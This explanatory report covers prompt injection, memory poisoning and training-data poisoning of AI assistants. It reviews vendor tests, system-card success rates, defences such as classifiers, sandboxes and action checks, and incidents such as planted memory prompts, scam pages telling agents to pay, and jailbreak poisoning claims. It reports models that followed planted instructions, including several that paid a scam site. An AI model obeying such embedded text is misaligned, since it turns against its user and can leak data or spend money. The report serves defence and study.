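Some companies have tried to change what AI assistants remember in order to market themselves. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Someone who clicked one on a finance blog and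 asked about investments a month later might get an answer that relied on that blog.

Microsoft does not say how many of these attempts succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The prompts came through links, not through wiki edits or comments, although Microsoft lists instructions embedded in web pages as another way to reach an assistant's memory.

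Whether an attack uses a link affects which defences apply. A system that trusts its user and distrusts web pages would trust the text from a clicked link, because it arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft also warns that if an assistant has saved a note that a website is reliable, it may extend that trust to comments that strangers leave there.

An agent can also save a plain claim from a page to its memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names a false "official" booking service, and saves the name as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the service. For experimental evidence, the article cites MINJA, a 2025 study in which researchers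 without access to the memory store got false records into agents' memories in over 95% of attempts. The full attack succeeded in over 70%. A later paper on agents for medical records points out that the MINJA tests took place under idealised conditions.

Forcepoint proposes storing every memory with its source, the source type, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. A new memory that contradicts an old one would wait until the user decides between them, and memories about payments or security contacts would face stricter checks. Recording the source also lets the operator find and delete every memory that came from a page later found to contain planted text. TechRadar objects that scoring makes poisoning harder without changing how an agent treats a memory that gets through.

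Microsoft and TechRadar both advise people to review their assistant's saved memories now and then. Users can catch strange entries this way, but they may overlook a sensible-looking one about a travel company. A developer could go further and let the assistant save only what the user has typed. The assistant would then not retain useful information from documents, and a request from a clicked link would still count as typed text unless the software marked it separately.

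### Teaching models to ignore embedded commands

Labels that mark fetched text as untrusted work only as well as the model's training allows. Reco, a security vendor, tested an agent that handled sales records and ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The developer had instructed the model to treat everything in a record as data and never to follow instructions found there. The model still followed a note the testers had planted in one record and looked up deals with an unrelated company. One failure in a vendor's test does not show how often such attacks succeed, but it does show that an explicit rule does not always stop them.

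Developers therefore train models on examples of the attack. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write realistic injected instructions, then fine-tuned its Gemini models to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. According to SecurityWeek, one type of attack, which can keep trying and adapt to the model's responses, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email test. It still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had this training.

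Google added more defenses around the model, including classifiers that look for injected instructions, removal of suspicious links, and user confirmation for certain actions. Anthropic runs similar classifiers, which it calls probes, on the text that tools return before the model acts on it.

### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed figures for four kinds of test, three of which used strong attackers. For coding and for operating a computer through its screen, the company used Shade, an attack program from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had trained on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The browsing test used attacks that people had developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts per scenario.

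| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without added safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

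The fourth test was Gray Swan's public benchmark, which uses 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic reports that, without protections aimed at injection, attacks on its model succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The stronger version of Shade raised the attack success rate in coding sixfold without any change to the model, so a low score partly reflects the attacker's limits. Anthropic considers that attacker much more powerful than a real one, who would not know the target system and would risk detection with every attempt. That is fair for someone attacking one company's agent, but a person who plants text on a popular page gets a new attempt each time an agent reads it. At a success rate of 0.1% per reading, text on a page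 that agents read 100,000 times would succeed about 100 times, if it were as good as the benchmark's attacks and the agents were as robust as Fable 5.1.

The zero for browsing also needs careful interpretation, because even if one in every hundred such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 110 would find none about a third of the time (0.99^110 ≈ 0.33).

One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter that hands dangerous cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter diverted about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be less robust than this suggests, since the filter probably diverted many of the most dangerous requests. Still, assessing a product requires knowing which model will answer.

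In OpenAI's tests, indirect injection is much harder to stop than a user's own attempts to override the rules. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in emails, web pages and other material. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives October figures for a newer model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not estimate how often real systems fail. They also cannot be ranked against Anthropic's, because the attacks were different.

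Scores also go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, after the benchmark gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent tests, though its added safeguards closed the gap. The more recent Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reports, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, introduces a successor to Fable 5.1. An operator who changes models should repeat the tests on the new one, with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

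### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Even if some attacks will always get through, the operator can limit what they achieve. According to Anthropic's card, an agent is dangerous when it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. A research agent that reads public pages and writes a report doesn't need a mailbox or a payment card, and without them it cannot follow a planted instruction to forward messages or buy something. When a task needs both capabilities, the operator can split it between one part that reads strangers' text but cannot send anything and another that can send things but never sees that text directly. The split fails if the first part includes the planted instruction in its summary, so it works best when only fixed fields, such as a date or a price, pass between the two.

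A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer. The agent can still do a lot of damage if the operator leaves it with saved passwords and unrestricted internet access.

*Human confirmation* means the software asks the user before taking a risky action, such as making a payment or deleting files. It fails if the request looks routine, or if the user has approved so many that they no longer read them. Approving a tool only once also gives little protection. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool changed its own description after installation and so misdirected another tool that the user had already approved. The user therefore has to see the particular action, including where the money or data will go.

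Anthropic's auto mode partly replaces these questions with a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous. It works with the probes on incoming text, so an attack has to get past both. No attacks succeeded against this combination in the browsing test, but it did much worse in a different product. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a summary of a post by the developer Simon Willison, reports an attack that got past it 80% of the time. The summary recommends isolated environments with limited network access and no stored credentials.

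### Which defences also limit a backdoor

Defences that check what goes out would also help against a backdoor in the weights, while those that check what comes in would not. This is an inference from how the defences work, since none of the tests above involved a model with a backdoor.

Checks on incoming text look for instructions, but a backdoor doesn't need one. Its trigger can be an ordinary phrase in the user's own request, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. In that case, labeling fetched text doesn't help because the trigger isn't in it, and a probe can't detect a command because there is none. Training a model to put its user's request above a web page's instructions doesn't help either, because no page's instructions conflict with the request.

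Permissions, sandboxes and checks on outgoing actions can all stop a harmful command, whether a web page or a backdoor caused it.

| Defence | Instruction on a page | False claim on a page | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling fetched text and training models to ignore commands in it | Makes compliance rarer | No effect | No effect |
| Classifiers that look for injected instructions | Stop many attacks | Little effect | Little effect |
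| Blocking user-generated sites | Stops it on those sites | Stops it on those sites | Helps only if the trigger is on such a site |
| Limited permissions and sandboxes | Limit the damage | Help only if the claim leads to an action | Limit the damage |
| Classifier or person checking each action | Stops actions it recognises as harmful | Helps only if the claim leads to an action | Stops actions it recognises as harmful |

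Action checks have two weaknesses against backdoors. First, a checking model built from the same base model as the agent may have the same backdoor and misbehave on the same trigger. Fixed rules, such as a list of addresses the agent may contact, don't have this problem, and a checking model from another developer is less likely to. Second, many planted behaviours involve no suspicious action. Slanting advice towards one company produces only text, and adding a subtle flaw to a program looks like ordinary coding until somebody reviews the code.

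One practical advantage of outgoing checks is that an operator can test them without first finding a backdoor. The operator can make the agent's software attempt a harmless but forbidden action, such as contacting an unlisted address that the operator controls, and see whether anything stops it.

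## Judging reports of real incidents

People have planted instructions and false claims on live websites, and some AI products have repeated them. The evidence that planted text has changed a commercial model through its training is much weaker. News reports often call both "data poisoning", so readers have to work out which one a report describes.

### Four questions to ask

In a laboratory study, the researchers know what they planted and can train a clean model for comparison. Someone who reports an incident in a commercial model usually has only its replies, and the same reply can have several causes. These questions help to tell them apart:

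| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model learn the text in training or fetch it at the time? | The result recurs with search and memory switched off | The text had been online for months |
| Did an earlier version behave differently? | The same prompt fails on a version trained before the text appeared | The behaviour seems new |
| Did anyone inspect the training data? | Someone found the text in the corpus, or in a public dataset that the developer used | The text was on a public page |
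| Could the user's own prompt explain the result? | The same request fails without the suspected trigger | One striking reply |

The first answer also determines the repair, because deleting the page helps only if the system fetched the text.

Timing can sometimes rule out training as the cause of an incident. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the writer in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. No developer could plausibly have collected the page, trained a model on it and released that model within a day, so despite the piece's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search.

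### The DeepSeek R1 claim

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) claims that planted text reached a commercial model through training. Pliny, a pseudonymous writer known for jailbreaks, keeps a public collection of them on GitHub that covers more than 25 models. The post reports that a short prompt got DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to drop its restrictions, and concludes that the model must have trained on the collection or drawn on it in some way.

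The post gives two main pieces of evidence. The first is that R1 had no web access, so it could not have fetched the jailbreaks. The second is a delay of about six months. In July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, predicted that planted text would take that long to show an effect because developers retrain their models only at intervals. The R1 result came at the end of January 2025.

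The lack of web access is useful evidence because it rules out a live page as the source. The delay adds little evidence of planting, since a model released in January 2025 would show a similar delay for anything it had learned from the web of mid-2024, whether or not somebody had planted it.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not report looking at R1's training data or trying the prompt on an earlier DeepSeek model. The confirmation the post lists is Figueroa's own message on X about the same result.

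The prompt is a bigger problem, because it named Pliny and included instructions for the model. R1 could have learned Pliny's reputation from news articles or social media and followed the instructions without training on the collection. The prompt could also be an ordinary jailbreak of the kind Hughes and colleagues found, which works whether or not a model has a backdoor.

R1 could plausibly have trained on the collection, which was public and on a site that developers commonly use for training data. But the post does not show that the collection caused the reply. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so anyone could still run two checks. The first is to replace Pliny's name with an invented one. If the prompt works just as well, the request alone probably explains the result. If it works only with the real name, the model's knowledge of Pliny matters, though that knowledge could have come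 from articles about the jailbreaks. The second check is to try the original prompt on a model whose training data is older than the collection.

### The Qwen 2.5-Max case

Pliny also jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model and gave a different explanation. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Pliny said the prompt used the model's search tool to fetch text that Pliny had put online months earlier. The model then produced obscene song lyrics that it should have refused to write.

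Some observers called this training-data poisoning, although Pliny had not. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection and added that the same text could become data poisoning if a model later trained on it.

The Qwen case shows why a long delay cannot settle the R1 claim. The Qwen text had also been online for months before anyone saw an effect, yet Pliny, who planted it, credits live search. Repeating the prompt with the search tool switched off would test that explanation, but The Stack reports no such test. The attribution therefore depends mainly on Pliny's account, which at least describes how the text could have reached the model.

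### How common planted instructions are

Single cases are weak evidence of how often people plant instructions. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. They then reviewed the matches by hand, labelling similar ones in groups.

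The review was necessary because only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl (43%) were real. The others included tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection. A developer who searched a corpus the same way and deleted every match would also delete a lot of writing about prompt injection.

The study reports 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl alone, the team found instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. Using all 11,722 pages gives about one in 100,000, which slightly overstates the rate because some of them came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, where the team looked only for pages that matched its phrases. The 9,676 pages were on just 285 hosts, because some sites repeat the same text on many pages.

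Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, and people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, wrote another 17.6%. Only 1.8% came from comments and similar user contributions. These appeared on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million, so the study gives little evidence that hidden commands are already common in comment sections.

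About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers never display. More than half were in response headers, the information a server sends along with a page, and others were in code comments or metadata. Some of the rest were hidden by page styling, so about 87% in total were invisible to readers. Text extraction would keep most of these instructions out of a corpus like Olmo 3's, though text hidden by styling is more likely to get through if the extraction program misses the styling.

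The instructions can stay online for a long time. The team looked for older copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained the instruction. This isn't the share of all planted instructions that last a year, because the team started with instructions that were still online in October 2025 and so probably missed any that moderators had removed within a few days.

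### What the instructions were for

Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. One instruction can have several purposes, so the shares of instructions with each purpose add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems | 4,093 | 27% |
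| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replacing the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtaining secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

The team classifies disruption as offensive, but much of it may be self-defence. Site operators wrote most of the instructions, which mainly targeted crawlers and other programs that collect data. The team sees a conflict between the owners of content and the companies that collect it automatically. Attempts to steal information were rare, but they targeted customer-support systems and other agents that may have access to private data.

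To see whether models obeyed, the team took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one, presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest (3.9%) when models received only plain text, which gives no sign that the instruction was hidden on the page. Small models given plain text obeyed 8% of the time. Closed commercial models obeyed in five of 800 runs across all formats.

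Some of the low rates reflect failed runs rather than resistance. When models received the complete server response, they followed the instruction only 0.2% of the time, but 25.8% of those runs ended in an error because the input was too long for some models. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted text but obeyed it anyway.

The wording in these attacks was also mostly crude and repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instances. Their low success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a skilled attacker, such as the ones Anthropic used in its tests, would do. The test also covered only summaries, not what an agent with tools would have done next.

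Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses new wording, most other languages and text inside images. It also misses plain false claims and documents meant to plant a backdoor in training. The rate of one page in 124,000 covers only one kind of planted text and may have risen since October 2025. The team cites a Google analysis in which malicious injections in Common Crawl increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

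### Two scam sites

Measuring attempts does not show whether anyone lost money. The security company Zscaler examined two sets of fraudulent pages more closely (summarised by Mascellino, July 2026). One set posed as software documentation and contained instructions for AI agents to pay about $3 for a licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat the imitation as the official site.

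Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it in an isolated environment with 26 models. Four made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, along with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the imitation when the real site was available for comparison. Without the real site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation in one set-up and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

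These results show that the pages could trick some widely used models. They are less useful for estimating risk, because Zscaler reports which models failed but not how often, and a real user might set a spending limit or have to approve each payment.

No real agent has been confirmed as a victim of the scam. SC Media reports that the scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the page requested. Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the wallet in earlier scams. The page also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet. Even a payment of the requested amount would not prove that an agent sent it, because the page showed the same demand to human developers.

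### Reports from forum moderators

Moderators see planted text before it reaches an AI, so they can report attempts that a search for hidden commands would miss. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental medicine, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy (PPC Land, 2026).

According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said companies were posting there to influence the answers AI search engines draw from Reddit, a practice marketers call AI-engine optimisation (AEO). The moderators also blamed growing interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts, so manipulation was only part of their reason.

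404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* includes an example that a moderator later sent the outlet. Someone who seemed to be an ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app, then added a link to the app after others had replied. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots to add comments, and eventually deleted the thread. The moderator knows the forum, so the suspicion is reasonable, but the article gives no independent proof of who wrote the post.

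A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has detected manipulated content for 20 years, and that such marketing can backfire when users recognise it. The spokesperson did not say how much manipulated content Reddit misses. Users may also miss it, because a short recommendation from a company can look exactly like one from a customer.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, who ran the simulated attack on questions about supplements, write that the moderators changed their rules after publicity about the study. The order of events is uncertain, because 404 Media reported the ban a week before it reported the study, although a draft of the study may have circulated earlier.

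The moderators' reports are good evidence that people in the supplement trade have a motive to influence AI answers and that moderators believe some are trying, but they don't show that the attempts worked. To establish that, someone would have to find a suspicious post, ask AI search tools relevant questions while it was online, and ask them again after it was removed to see whether the answers changed.

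### A search for past attacks on image datasets

Researchers can also look for attacks that nobody reported. After showing how cheaply an attacker could buy a dataset's expired domains, Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found no evidence of an attack on either dataset.

This result is more informative than an absence of complaints, because the team knew what traces such an attack would leave. But the search could miss an attacker who had served altered images for a few months and then let the domain expire again. It covered only one method on two image datasets, so it provides no evidence about wiki edits or comments in a text corpus.

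### Poisoning as protest

Some people plant bad data openly because they object to how companies build or use AI. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their hope that less reliable models will discourage companies from taking creative work without permission or building ever larger systems. Artists have used a tool called Nightshade to alter images before publishing them. The changes are almost invisible to people but are meant to make the images harder for an AI to learn from.

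Other projects target text and code. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty code. Nobody knew then how many sites would take part.

The Reddit group r/poisonai writes false stories for AI systems to repeat. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group r/poison, reports that it was created in January and had 46,000 followers in August. Many followers may just read the posts, so the number of people planting text could be far smaller.

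The group has had at least one visible effect on a deployed product. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature falsely told users that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the answer partly to the group, which had been spreading a false story about Vice President Vance dying of rabies, and partly to the AI drawing false connections between several sources.

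The available evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's chatbot read the false story about Trump live from Reddit when answering, although the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, calls this data poisoning. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says that the chatbot used Reddit as its source and has since stopped repeating the story. A company can drop a source or block an answer within hours, whereas retraining a model takes much longer. The incident is therefore good evidence that a protest can briefly change what an AI product tells people, but not that this one changed a model's weights.

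Protesters who want to make a model worse at everything have a harder task. Judging by Halder and colleagues' results, a few thousand posts among billions of documents would have very little effect. TechRadar also points out that developers filter their data before training. That objection is weaker for faulty code, because most of it passed the filters in tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues.

A more serious objection is that the harm may fall on the wrong people. TechRadar warns that smaller systems in hospitals, banks or government agencies may be easier to poison than ChatGPT, because they often learn from narrower data with fewer security checks. Users of AI search also see a false story before the company can correct it. The rabies case damaged the reputation of DuckDuckGo, which runs other companies' models and had been promoting a version of its search engine without AI.

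Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. An artist whose work a company has already used doesn't gain payment or control when a chatbot repeats a false story. Protesters could reply that polite requests have not worked either. Websites can publish a robots.txt file asking crawlers to stay away, but Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents do not consistently respect it. They call for a standard way to state how AI systems may use a page, and a way to enforce it, so that site owners would have less reason to plant hostile instructions.
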